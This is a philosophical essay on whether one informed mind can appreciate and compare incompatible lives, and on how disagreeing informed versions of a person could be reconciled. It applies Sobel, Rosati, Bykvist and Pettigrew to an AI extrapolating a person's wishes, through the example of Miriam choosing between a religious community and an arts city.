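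Producing agreement is not always wrong. Real neighbours talk, make concessions and grow fond of things they once disliked, and nobody thinks their eventual agreement is worthless because they might have reached another. But they took part in reaching it, whereas the Miriam who would have to live in the settlement has never met Daniel, and her extrapolated version made the concessions for her. The distance between Miriam and that version helps in judging whether the AI is acting on her wishes. If the AI could explain the concessions and she would readily accept them, it has some claim to be doing so. If she would accept them only after the upbringing that produced them, her acceptance gives the AI no independent reason to think it found the right answer.

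## Whether one informed mind can appreciate incompatible lives

So far, every informed version of Miriam has had a preference between the religious community (A) and the city of the arts (B), but she may still be badly placed to judge between them. After years in a community like A, she knows how it feels to observe its religious calendar, but she may understand life among painters only about as well as a tourist does. An AI could tell her every fact about B that she has missed. Several philosophers have argued that for some pairs of lives, neither these facts nor anything else would be enough for her to judge well.

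Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person has an informed preference between two lives only if she appreciates both.
2. A person can appreciate some lives only by living them, or by having the character that they form.
3. For some pairs of such lives, whatever enables a person to appreciate one prevents her from appreciating the other.
4. So for those pairs, no single informed version of a person has an informed preference between the two lives.

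The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. It applies only to some pairs, since Miriam needs no special experience to see that the mixed town (C) is better than the same town with worse water (D).

Three philosophers published versions of the argument against full-information accounts within about a year of each other. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, focused on experience. He doubted that a single consciousness could hold what it is like to live every life open to a person, and concluded that the whole approach was unworkable. Rosati focused on character, and argued that only a certain sort of person can appreciate certain lives. Loeb pointed out that someone who goes through so much experience may become bored, bitter or indifferent. He also argued that no single theory can satisfy both of the intuitions that make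 full information attractive, one about motivation and the other about knowledge. They conflict here because, as a judge learns more about every possible life, her motives may come to resemble Miriam's less.

### What only living a life can teach

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill ranked kinds of pleasure by the preferences of competent judges, who had to be equally acquainted with both kinds being compared and equally capable of enjoying them. A fool content with his own pleasures does not qualify, because he knows only those pleasures. Mill also thought people could lose the capacity for nobler feelings, which he compared to a tender plant that dies without nourishment. He thought people with high aspirations in their youth may later settle for lower pleasures because they can no longer enjoy the higher ones, so their choice is not evidence against the higher pleasures.

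Mill could disqualify these people because he thought the loss went only one way. For Miriam it may go both ways, since years of prayer may leave her unable to care much about a gallery opening, and years in a studio may leave her unable to pray. If an AI dismissed every judge who had lost a capacity that one of the lives requires, it might have no judges left.

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave a modern argument for premise 2 in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience can teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, and it can also change what she cares about. Having a first child often does both. Cath sets out Paul's reasoning about this case in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*. Before a person has a child, she cannot know what it will be like for her, so she cannot know its subjective value, which for Paul is the value of what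 it is like to have the experience. She therefore cannot rationally decide by comparing that value with the subjective value of remaining childless.

Cath notes that the step about knowledge draws on the same intuitions as Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen colour. Many people think Mary learns something when she first sees red. If they are right, someone could know every fact in an encyclopaedia of religious life and still learn something from her first year in A.

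Paul's conclusion concerns people who have not yet had the experience. Extrapolation seems well suited to that problem, since an AI can model a version of Miriam who has lived in A, but it runs into difficulty when the same Miriam must also have lived in B.

People can also make reasonable guesses about experiences they have never had. Zimmerman (2020) describes this as inductive inference from a person's past experience, current preferences and understanding of how the world is organised. Miriam has never been a painter, but she may have spent whole days absorbed in difficult work, or lived among people who argue late into the night, and she knows how much she liked it. The inference uses a Bayesian model that does not fix the number of kinds of experience in advance, so she can allow for the chance that painting belongs to a kind that is new to her. She ends up with an uncertain forecast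 of life in B, which is less than appreciation but more than Paul's argument seems to allow.

Anton Tupa went further in his 2006 doctoral thesis, arguing that a judge with enough propositional knowledge (knowledge that certain things are so) could assess a life flawlessly without taking up its viewpoint. He wrote that he had "a hard time seeing" how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important sense. He also thought Sobel was asking for better judgement than people manage in even their most reliable daily comparisons.

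Tupa is right that knowing what a life is like is not enough to know how good it is. An AI could tell Miriam that members of the community feel close to God during a long fast, and she could take this into account without having fasted. But full-information accounts rank lives only by what the person would want, and this may depend on how vividly she grasps the facts, which is why Brandt asked for vivid information in his cognitive psychotherapy. Miriam might be unmoved by an accurate description of the fast but moved by a week of fasting. Someone who accepts Tupa's reply has to explain why her reaction to the description should count instead.

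Yudkowsky replied, in the discussion under Muehlhauser and crazy88's post, that living a life can also make someone a worse judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea. An AI could know this, and know how powerful the craving would be, but that knowledge wouldn't give it a reason to give him heroin. He therefore suggested that extrapolation should model how a person would judge possible future experiences by their current values, including their values about acquiring new desires and having them fulfilled. He contrasted this with "direct empathy", in which the extrapolated volition would take on each future self's urges at full strength.

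The heroin example shows that someone who has lived a life is not always the best judge of it. It is less help with A and B, because almost everyone agrees that addiction distorts judgement, but people disagree about whether devotion does. A painter may think the community has captured Miriam, while her teachers there may think the city has distracted the painter from what matters. An AI would need a view about which life is better before it could treat one as a drug and the other as an education, and Miriam's current values can supply that view only if she already leans one way. Yudkowsky admitted that his suggestion repackages the difficulty. Someone still has to work out how an extrapolated volition could care about a person's future selves without simply adopting their desires.

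### Living both lives

Suppose Miriam must live in both places before she can judge between them. Sobel considered two ways an informed version of a person could gain that much experience.

In the serial model, the informed person lives one life after another and remembers the earlier ones, and these memories change the later lives. Sobel later illustrated the problem with first kisses. Someone who has already had many of her possible first kisses can't experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, imagines a judge who lives through 1963 in each of many lives. The news of John F. Kennedy's assassination has its real effect on the judge only in the first of these lives. In later lives the judge already knows about it, and so doesn't learn what it is like for people hearing it for the first time.

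If Miriam lived in A first, she would arrive in B as someone who had left a religious community, and her life there would differ from that of someone who grew up among artists. If she lived in B first, she would enter A as a convert. An AI could simulate both orders and learn how much the order matters, but in neither simulation would Miriam know both lives as their lifelong members know them.

The amnesia model is meant to solve this. Miriam lives in A, forgets it, and then lives in B, so nothing from A affects her life in B while she is living it. Afterwards, she recovers her memories of both. Campbell compares the process to a dream that the dreamer takes for reality while it lasts and recalls vividly on waking. However, Miriam compares the two lives at the end, when she remembers both.

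Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarise Sobel's objection to this model. Suddenly recalling a life from one evaluative viewpoint may be very unlike living it from another, so the judge who wakes up may be unable to evaluate the lives she has led. Suppose that during a fast in A, Miriam was certain that God was near. When she wakes, she remembers the hunger, the singing and the certainty, but also thirty years in B, during which she came to think that nobody was listening. She can recall having been certain without being certain now. If the certainty was part of what made the fast valuable to her, she can remember every detail of the experience and still lack something she needs to appreciate it. The same problem arises with appreciating B if the certainty returns, because the city's freedom may then seem to her like the freedom of someone who is lost.

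This difficulty is greatest for lives that involve convictions. A person can remember how two ice creams tasted whatever she believes. But she cannot believe both that God is near and that God does not exist, and what she believes about God affects how she sees a religious life and an atheist one when she remembers them.

Sobel also worried that the amnesia process might drive the judge mad. We could require a sane judge, but that would rule out every adequate candidate if anyone similar enough to Miriam to speak for her would go mad. This seems a serious possibility for someone who wakes with the memories of ten thousand lives, but less so for someone who wakes with the memories of two. People lose or find a faith and live for decades afterwards with clear memories of how things used to look. They are usually sane, though many say they can no longer see what they once saw in the life they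 left. The worry about madness therefore matters less for a choice between A and B than the worry about memory.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 avoid amnesia by giving each life to a different informed version of the person and having these versions vote and trade in a parliament. They accept that no member could compare her own life with all the others, and that members might therefore overrate or underrate parts of their own lives.

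### The character of the judge

Rosati's objection would remain even if memory worked perfectly. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains it by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavor. A person's tastes will be the same whether she eats licorice ice cream or peach. But if she chooses between becoming very attentive to other people's feelings and staying stubbornly obtuse about them, her choice also determines which sensibilities she develops and which she stifles. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

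Norlin thinks Rosati showed that anyone who tries to imagine such an adviser runs into vexing problems, but not that such an adviser is impossible. Murphy (1999) quotes a related thought from Sobel, that the limitations full information removes help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. Miriam may love a particular community partly because she has known few others, or value her one career because she could not have had six. Murphy compares Sobel's point with the complaint that the imaginary choosers in Rawls's theory of justice are too detached from the particular contexts that make decisions possible.

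An adviser with a definite character has the opposite problem. Campbell, adapting an example from Rosati, imagines an obtuse adviser who experiences each life fully from the inside but becomes obtuse again whenever he wakes. He can compare lives only when he is awake, so he always compares them obtusely. Campbell replies that experiencing so many other perspectives would probably make the adviser less obtuse. He adds that the traits of the person living a life determine what stands out in it at the time, so an adviser with an excellent memory would recall what mattered to that person, not what would have mattered to the adviser himself.

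The reply about memory is the better one. If experience makes the adviser less obtuse, it has changed his character in a way that favours the sympathetic life, since he can no longer see what an obtuse person likes about not having to notice other people. Few readers will mind this, because few think an obtuse life is good. With A and B, it would matter a great deal whether the judge's travels had weakened her devotion or her doubt.

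Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, likewise argues against Rosati that enough memory would allow a person to appreciate differing viewpoints. He welcomes changes in what people want as they learn more. Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations and therefore cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's motivations include her ideals. If Miriam already hopes to become more devout, her informed version can use this hope in choosing between A and B, even though Miriam does not yet have that character.

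His reply about ideals works when a person has an ideal that bears on the choice. It doesn't help Miriam if she is unsure what kind of person to become, which is when she most needs advice. His reply about memory depends on what appreciation involves. A good memory could preserve what happened in A, how it felt, and what Miriam thought of it at the time, but her informed version must still use some set of concerns to choose between the two lives. If she uses the concerns she had in A or in B, she will probably favour the life in which she had them. The concerns she had before she went to either place may not settle the matter, and averaging all three sets would produce a character that nobody has had.

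Norlin reports another of Rosati's examples, which shows that an adviser can be better informed than the person she advises and still fail to represent that person's point of view. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults has no idea how uncomfortable this makes them. To understand their discomfort, her adviser must be able to empathise with them. But if the person lacks empathy, she may have no interest in what an empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

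### Comparing lives two at a time

Campbell makes the comparison easier by having his judge consider only two lives at a time. She can return to each as often as she likes, and amnesia makes every visit like the first. This also answers Loeb's worry about boredom, at least while the judge is living the lives. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one for each she cannot decide, and none for each it loses. Suppose she cannot decide between lives X and Y, or between Y and Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. X scores 1 + 2 = 3, Y scores 1 + 1 = 2, and Z scores 0 + 1 = 1. The totals rank the three lives even though she could not decide two of the comparisons.

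Campbell's judge rates how satisfying each life feels from the inside. She is not asked which life is better or which one she wants. Campbell insists on this difference because the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, which an informed person would hopefully not want. He assumes that every life falls somewhere on a single scale of satisfaction, and he expects all competent judges to agree because they would be reporting a fact about the experience. On that assumption, it makes sense to treat an undecided comparison as a failure to detect a small difference, and to make up for it with the other comparisons.

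The scores would be misleading if the judge used them to find out which life is better overall. Let E be a somewhat worse religious community than A, and F a somewhat worse city than B. The judge is sure that A is better than E and B better than F, but she cannot decide between either religious life and either city life. A gets two points against E, one against B and one against F, for a total of four. B also gets four, which makes A and B look equally good.

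However, her answers do not fit any single scale if she notices every difference above a certain size and no smaller one. She notices that A is above E but sees no difference between A and F, so F must be higher than E. She also notices that B is above F but sees no difference between B and E, so E must be higher than F. These conclusions contradict each other, so her indecision must have another source, such as the lack of a common standard for the two kinds of life, which the equal scores hide.

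Campbell concedes that nobody can fully appreciate a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at the same moment. But he points out that the same is true of chocolate and strawberry ice cream, which people compare without difficulty. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that both appreciations be simultaneous, but a weaker answer to Rosati. A person's sense of taste stays the same from one flavor to the next, while someone who comes to delight in relieving suffering may find her memories of cruelty horrifying. Campbell's judge can ignore that horror because it does not affect how satisfying the cruel life was at the time. But the horror may be the correct response to that life, so a judge who has to say which life is better cannot ignore it.

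Sobel has since become more hopeful about comparing possible futures in pairs. In a review of Sobel's 2016 essay collection, *From Valuing to Value*, Bramble describes a postscript in which Sobel doubts that his own view of well-being requires so much experience in one consciousness. A series of paired comparisons might be enough, and not every future would have to be compared with every other. Bramble remains as pessimistic as Sobel was in 1994 about whether anyone could build a reasonably detailed ranking this way.

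One reason for pessimism is that a person may be unable to appreciate both A and B, even if she doesn't have to consider the other ten thousand lives. An AI might try to avoid the direct comparison by finding a chain of intermediate lives, each close enough to the next for one person to appreciate both. The chain could run from A to a slightly less strict community, then through the mixed town C to the city B. If every step were an improvement, B would be better than A. But Miriam may think that each step from A to C makes things worse and each step from C to B makes things better. She then knows that A and B are both better than C, but she cannot tell from the chain which of the two to choose. She would have to weigh the total loss from A to C against the total gain from C to B, and there may be no single informed version of her who can appreciate both.

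In a postscript, Sobel also considers evaluating each life separately. An AI could measure how far a person's preferences within a life are satisfied, perhaps 74%, and treat that figure as the life's value to her, so no judge would need to appreciate two lives. But if Miriam's preferences are 74% satisfied in A and 70% satisfied in B, A may score higher only because people there learn to want less. Mill's fool, content with a fool's pleasures, would get an excellent score. Bramble objects that a person's preferences about how her life is going can't be informed enough to have authority if she knows little about the other lives she might have led. Meeting this objection would require the comparison that the method was supposed to avoid.

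### An AI's model of a person

Many of these difficulties concern what a human being can remember or endure, and some LessWrong readers complained that Sobel made the ideal adviser too human. An AI's model of Miriam need not become bored or go mad. It also need not forget A to examine B, because a computer can store information about both, and Yudkowsky thought this removed the amnesia problem. Loeb appeals to the laws of psychology, but a materialist can reply that these laws describe only some of the minds that physics allows.

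The reply answers the objections about boredom and madness, and it may answer the one about faulty memory. It is less effective against the objection that convictions or characters conflict. An AI could model both the Miriam who lives in A and the Miriam who lives in B, each of whom fully appreciates her own life, but the two would probably have opposed preferences. To get a single preference, the AI could construct one mind that draws on both models, though it would have to decide how devout to make that mind. Perhaps it could design a mind that appreciates both lives at once and still has a stable preference, but the stranger that mind had to be, the less reason there would be to treat its preference as Miriam's.

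One commenter under Muehlhauser and crazy88's post suggested that the person should set criteria in advance, for example by weighting happiness, a long life and influence on the world. An AI could score each possible life by these criteria, and the person could choose from the top ten. Someone replied that if she already had such well-defined weights, the rest of the procedure would be unnecessary. The difficulty for Miriam is that she would learn, or acquire, the weights by living in one place or the other. If she fixes them now, she relies on her present guess about both places.

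Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model possible lives abstractly, because simulating a life in enough detail might create a conscious person who really lived it. But if Miriam can appreciate A only by experiencing it, as premise 2 implies for some lives, then an abstract model without experiences appreciates A no better than Mary appreciates red before she sees it. If the abstract model does appreciate A, then experience is not necessary, and Tupa was right. Yudkowsky said he had no good idea how an extrapolated volition could have values about conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

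Without resolving this, an AI could predict that Miriam would choose A after ten years there, even if it had no idea what those years would be like, just as a doctor can predict that a patient will want more morphine without having taken any. From this prediction, the AI would learn the preference of a person who appreciates A. To compare A with B, it would also need to know how that person would feel about B if she appreciated it equally well, and if premise 3 is true, there may be no person who appreciates both for the AI to make predictions about.

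### The "better off dead" objection

An informed version of a person may also judge her ordinary life too harshly because the informed version has known something much better. In Sobel's example, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 present it, someone who has experienced a kind of perfection views her actual self's life as people might view their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. She may conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. But she may be responding to how much she would lose by returning to that life, rather than to how good or bad it is for the person who lives it.

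Yudkowsky traced the problem to a known feature of human judgement. According to prospect theory, an account of how people actually make decisions, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, and a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose, for illustration, that a life can be worth anything from 0, where it is no better than being dead, to 100. The actual Miriam is at 30, so an improvement to 40 is a gain of 10 for her. An informed version of her at 100 would recoil from a life at 40, even though it is well above 0, because she would see it as a loss of 60, which at a ratio of 2 feels as bad as a gain of 120 would feel good.

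Evaluations of this kind are inconsistent, and experimenters can use them to lead people into circular preferences. Yudkowsky therefore thought that, even without Sobel's objection, any procedure for extrapolating a person would have to replace such evaluations with evaluations of the outcomes themselves. The AI would then give the resulting volition an accurate model of the actual person, so that the volition could predict how she would experience her life. In the example, the volition would rate the improved life at 40 and also predict that Miriam would enjoy reaching it.

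This reply convincingly answers the objection as far as it concerns distance, but it assumes that the AI can find a value for each outcome that does not depend on the judge's own position, including the point at which a life stops being worth living. The example gave these values as numbers. For a real person, the AI would have to infer them from judgements that are all made from some position. The reply also does not apply to A and B. A version of Miriam from the religious community may be dismayed by the city even if she regards the two lives as equally comfortable, because she is using different standards, not just judging from a higher point on the same scale.

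Another commenter proposed that the informed version would have no reason to recommend death, since she could recommend raising the actual person to her own level. An AI that could model such a version might also be able to do this in reality. But the actual person might not want to change so much, and the question was whether her life is worth living as it is. Shemmer's labourer, for example, can have a good life without learning to prove theorems.

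### How much appreciation a preference needs

Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms apply to theories that require full information. Murphy suggested that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape them, though he himself defended a theory of well-being based on actual desires. Norlin similarly suggested that Rosati might accept an account in which "full information" meant everything a person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. Rosati describes ordinary optimal conditions in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her.

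Shemmer proposes another limit. He argues that a fully informed self cannot reasonably want someone to want a thing unless she could acquire that desire rationally. What it can reasonably want for her therefore depends partly on what it could reliably convey to her. If Miriam's informed self learned the value of A by living there, and could say nothing that would get this across to her, it may not be entitled to recommend A. This limit protects Miriam from advice she could never understand, but it also favours whatever life is easiest to explain to her as she is now.

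If the requirement for being informed is modest, Miriam might meet it by spending a season in each place, talking to people who have moved in both directions, and reading what members of each community have written about their lives. Little about either life would then surprise her, though she would not know either one as its members do. People choose careers and spouses with less information, and nobody thinks that all of these choices are uninformed. But the result would depend more on accident, because with less information, more chance events could change her mind, such as a lonely winter in the city or a kind host in the religious community.

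"Appreciate" can mean grasping a life as fully as someone who lives it, or grasping it well enough to make a sensible choice. On the fuller meaning, it is plausible that nobody can appreciate both A and B, but doubtful that an informed preference requires so much. An informed preference does require appreciation in the weaker sense, but most people could probably achieve that for both lives. The argument works only if all the premises are true on the same meaning, so it depends most on premise 1. Someone who accepts that premise on the fuller meaning will find the other two hard to reject for at least some pairs of lives, especially those that depend on opposed convictions.

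Whether an imperfectly informed judge is good enough depends on the purpose of the extrapolation. Sobel, Rosati and Loeb were criticising a definition of what is good for a person, and a definition that relies on a perfectly informed judge fails if there can be no such judge. An AI that only needs an estimate can tolerate a judge who appreciates some lives imperfectly. It can still conclude that a life in prison would be worse for Miriam than either A or B, since a version of her could see this without understanding all three lives perfectly.

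The argument still works as a warning about bias. Each version of Miriam is likely to underestimate whichever of A and B she has not lived in, so an AI that consults only one version will make the same kind of error however carefully it questions her. An AI that consults both can correct part of this error by checking each version's expectations against the other's experience. If the Miriam from A expects painters to be lonely, and the Miriam from B reports that she hardly ever was, the AI can tell the Miriam from A about her mistake and ask again. It can do the same for boredom, money, friendship and anything else either of them can describe.

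After all these corrections, the Miriam from A may prefer B, in which case her earlier preference rested on a mistake. Or she may still prefer A while accepting everything the Miriam from B says about how life in B feels. The AI would then have no factual error left to correct. It might suspect that she still fails to appreciate something about B, but the Miriam from B could likewise suspect that she herself fails to appreciate something about A, and neither Miriam could settle the question by telling the other more.

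## When informed versions of the same person disagree

Suppose the two informed versions of Miriam have finished correcting each other, but one still wants to live in the religious community (A) and the other in the city of the arts (B). In Yudkowsky's terms, this is spread rather than muddle. The AI has two answers to what a well-informed Miriam would want, and she can live in only one place.

### Too many voices

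Muehlhauser and crazy88 call this the "too many voices" objection and trace it to Sobel's 1994 paper. Sobel's version concerns time. A person's outlook changes as she ages, so an informed Miriam at thirty may give different advice from an informed Miriam at sixty. Informed versions of her could also disagree because they had different upbringings or learned the same facts in a different order.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider three replies and find a difficulty in each. Picking one version, such as Miriam as she would be at a particular moment in her fifties, looks ad hoc. Combining the versions requires a rule for trading one version's wishes against another's. Anyone who says the versions would all agree has to argue for it.

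Trusting the version most like Miriam as she is now may not make the AI's choice much less arbitrary, though she would probably find that version's advice the easiest to understand. Suppose Miriam prays every day and spends most of her evenings at the theatre. The version from A has kept her oldest commitment, while the version from B has kept more of her friends and habits. Which is closer to her depends on whether the AI counts her values, weighs them by strength, or goes by how long she has held them. Extrapolation is also meant to correct her present outlook where it is mistaken, so a version's closeness to that outlook is a poor sign that it is right.

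Asking the versions which of them to trust doesn't help either. The version from A believes that years of study showed her things she had missed, and the version from B believes the same about her years among painters. Each would recommend the route that produced her, but so would a version the AI had turned into a fanatic.

Yudkowsky rejected the objection in a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, writing that there is "no such thing as 'too many voices'", only a limit on how many the available hardware can model. He thought a parliament was the best model so far for combining the different versions of a person. Another commenter asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody accepts one as the final answer to comparing well-being between people.

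Yudkowsky is right that more versions are better than fewer, but the difficulty is disagreement between them, which can arise with only two versions and is absent when a thousand all prefer A.

### Preferences that change with the life

The problem gets worse if the life a person leads determines what she prefers. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives the example of someone considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt demanding ideals of marriage, find that her own marriage falls short of them, and prefer being single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will prefer being married.

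Bykvist represents cases like this with a grid. Each row gives the attitudes that the person would have while leading one of the lives. Positive numbers mean that she favours a life as a whole, negative numbers that she disfavours it, and zero that she is indifferent. The marriage case might look like this:

| | Attitude to the married life | Attitude to the single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
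| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

In each row, the higher number belongs to the life she isn't leading. To find out which life is better for her, we might rely on two principles that both seem obvious:

1. A life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it.
2. If she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the first is better for her. Bykvist calls this Dominance.

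The marriage case doesn't bring these principles into conflict, because her preference reverses and Dominance therefore doesn't apply. But suppose we swap the two numbers in the top row, so that if she marries she will be indifferent to her marriage (0) and would dislike being single (−2). She would then prefer the married life whichever life she leads, since 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6. By Dominance, the married life is better for her. By the first principle, only the single life is good for her, because she would favour it if she led it, but would be indifferent to the married life if she led that. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so the two principles contradict each other.

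Giving up the first principle and keeping Dominance also leads to trouble. Take three lives, and suppose that a person leading the first ranks them third, first, second. Leading the second, she ranks them first, second, third. Leading the third, she ranks them second, third, first. Each ranking is consistent. But she prefers the first life to the second whichever of those two she leads, and the same holds for the second over the third and the third over the first. Dominance therefore implies that the first life is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first.

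Bykvist thinks full information would remove the problem in some cases. For example, a man who wants to marry only if he would keep wanting to be married will lose that desire when he learns that he wouldn't. But people's ideals aren't usually conditional in this way. Someone who believes that marriage is sacred doesn't think its value depends on her continuing to be glad of it. Likewise, the version of Miriam from A wants Miriam to live devoutly even if Miriam would stop wanting to, so she can accept that Miriam would flourish in the city and still advise against it.

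Bykvist's solution keeps the first principle and rejects Dominance. Each version's evaluation counts only for the life she leads. In the original marriage case, this means comparing the two numbers on the diagonal of the grid, the −2 that the married woman gives her marriage and the 6 that the single woman gives her single life. The single life is better for her, although while leading it she will think that marriage would have been better still. For Bykvist, how good a life is for her does not depend on how she would have felt about it had she never led it.

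This approach is attractive in Miriam's case because it ignores each version's opinion of the life she is worst placed to appreciate. It also gives a clear answer if one version likes her life and the other dislikes hers. But both versions of Miriam love their lives, so the diagonal contains two positive numbers, and the AI has to work out which is larger. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how strongly each version prefers her own life to something she is indifferent to. That gives each version a zero point, but the AI still needs a common unit for comparing distances from zero.

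The diagonal favours any life that trains people to be pleased with it, as does scoring each life by how far it satisfies a person's preferences. Bykvist guards against this by assuming that the attitudes are rational and autonomous and that the lives are equally worthwhile in other respects. An AI comparing A with B would have to establish that both assumptions hold before using his rule.

### Letting Miriam decide

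If the versions can't agree, perhaps the AI should defer to the actual Miriam. The simplest way is to go by her actual preferences, but these may change depending on the choice. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can either teach at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life she chose. If her actual preferences are the ones she has after the move, then whichever life she chooses is better for her. She would have to know what she was going to choose before she could find out which life was better, so finding out couldn't help her decide.

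The AI could avoid this by permanently using the preferences Miriam has today. The standard would then stay fixed, but the AI would be judging her life at seventy by her current preferences, even though she may have changed greatly by then. Today's preferences also contain the mistakes that extrapolation was supposed to remove.

A better arrangement would have the AI first extrapolate Miriam's informed versions and describe them to her. She would then pick one to trust, much as she might appoint a trustee. That version would judge what was best for her, without having to follow her present wishes on every point.

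By the time the least informed Miriam makes the final choice, the extrapolation has already excluded every plan that only an ignorant person would want, such as drinking the bleach. Her remaining ignorance can only affect which of several well-informed outlooks she adopts. If nothing makes one of them more authoritative than another, it seems reasonable to leave that choice to her.

The versions could instead vote on her behalf. But two versions who disagree will tie, and if the AI adds more, the result will depend on which ones it adds. Even a clear majority's choice might not appeal to Miriam. Some versions might have voted for the mixed town (C) as the least irreligious option they could get, and others as the least pious, so there may be no single reason for living there that she could adopt. If she instead chooses one version to trust, she at least gets a coherent outlook that appeals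 to her.

Her choice will be fragile, however, because Miriam might trust whichever of the two versions she hears from first. If the AI only predicts what she would choose, it will have to decide which order to simulate, which brings back the original problem of too many answers. If it actually asks her, she at least makes the choice herself, though whoever arranges the introductions has a great deal of influence over it.

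On a more radical view, no hypothetical self can settle the matter for Miriam. What she would want after a certain course of study is a fact about her, like her height, and she still has to decide what to make of it. If she learned that reflection would make her cruel, she could reject the reflective self and wonder what had gone wrong. She could leave that decision to a still more reflective self, but then she would have to choose how that self should reflect and whether to check its conclusions by further reflection, with no natural place to stop. Eventually she has to commit to something, and in doing so she partly creates the values by which she will judge her life. Living by one's informed preferences then looks less like discovery and more like the self-creation that existentialists described.

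The view is persuasive where the versions divide, and much less so where they agree. If every plausible version of Miriam would rather live in C than in the same town with worse water (D), she would need an unusual reason to overrule them. Where the versions divide, the view gives an AI an uncomfortable role. If choosing A would help to make Miriam someone for whom A is right, an AI that chooses A for her is deciding who she will be rather than finding out what she wants. Sometimes this is unavoidable, since somebody has to plan the settlement before its children are old enough to choose.

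### Averaging the selves

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He thinks that a person whose values change should give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. Each self has a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much that self values them, and the person chooses by a weighted average of the numbers. In symbols, the overall value of an outcome *x* is

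*V*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

where *u*ᵢ is the utility function of self *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Weighting the selves lets each one count without giving any of them a veto. The weights can also reflect considerations that a simple vote would miss. Miriam might give some weight to her younger self, who made sacrifices to learn the community's language, and less to a self so distant that she can barely imagine being her. But someone has to set the weights, and there may be several reasonable ways to do it.

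The utilities also have to be on a common scale. Suppose the version from A rates A at 10 and B at 2, while the version from B rates A at 4 and B at 9. With equal weights, A averages 7 and B averages 5.5, so A wins. If we multiply the second version's numbers by three, they still represent the same preferences, including preferences about gambles, because the unit was arbitrary. But A now averages 11 and B averages 14.5, so B wins. The average is meaningless without some reason to match one version's unit to the other's. The same problem arises when comparing well-being between different people.

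An AI would face a further problem if it extended Pettigrew's method from Miriam's future selves to her possible selves. Bykvist had already objected to scoring each life by averaging every possible self's opinion of it. A person might detest both of two lives if she led the first (−20 for each) and love both if she led the second (20 for each). Each life then averages zero, so the method rates them equally good, although she would hate living the first and love living the second.

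Adding versions can also reverse a judgement that the people most concerned share. In another of Bykvist's grids, a person rates one life at 0 and a second at 20, whichever of the two she leads. If she led a third life, however, she would rate the first at 50 and the second at 5. Adding up the three opinions gives the first life 50 and the second 45, so the self from the third life overturns the others' ranking of two lives she never led. An AI could avoid this by counting, for each life, only the selves that Miriam would have if she led it. But it would then have to compare the satisfaction of a lifelong member of A with that of a lifelong resident of B, as Bykvist's diagonal required.

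### How the two lives compare

All of these methods assume that there is some way to get from Miriam's versions to a choice. None of them explains how A and B are actually related in value when well-informed versions rank them differently. There are at least four possibilities:

- Ignorance: one life is better for her, or they are equally good, but nobody knows which.
- Vagueness: "better for Miriam" isn't precise enough to settle the matter, just as "bald" isn't precise enough to classify every head.
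- Incomparability: it is false that A is better, false that B is better, and false that they are equally good.
- Parity: none of those three relations holds, but the lives are still comparable, because they stand in a fourth relation.

People easily confuse vagueness with incomparability. In the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument, torekp sensibly objects that an account of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs. Torekp then suggests that two lives are incomparable if some informed versions of a person recommend one and some recommend the other. But the comparison with baldness suggests that the ranking is vague, because it isn't definitely false that a borderline case is bald, whereas it is definitely false that either of two incomparable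 lives is better than the other.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that some options that look tied are not. Let A* be the religious community with a slightly better water supply.

1. A isn't better for Miriam than B.
2. B isn't better for her than A.
3. A* is better for her than A.
4. A* isn't better for her than B.
5. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
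6. So A and B aren't equally good.

If two options were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But when someone is choosing between a life of prayer and a life of painting, better plumbing in one of them doesn't settle the choice. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz treated it as the mark of incommensurability when improving one option still doesn't make it better than the other. He thought reason does not determine which option to take in such cases.

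Miriam's versions produce the pattern automatically if the AI counts one life as better only when every version prefers it. The version from B prefers B to A, and still would if A had better water, while the version from A prefers A in both cases. Because this result comes from the AI's unanimity rule, it isn't independent evidence that the lives are incomparable. Each version has a complete ranking and thinks that one of the lives is better. Someone who favours the vagueness explanation can therefore treat the versions as different ways of making "better for Miriam" precise, all of which rank one life above the other but disagree about which.

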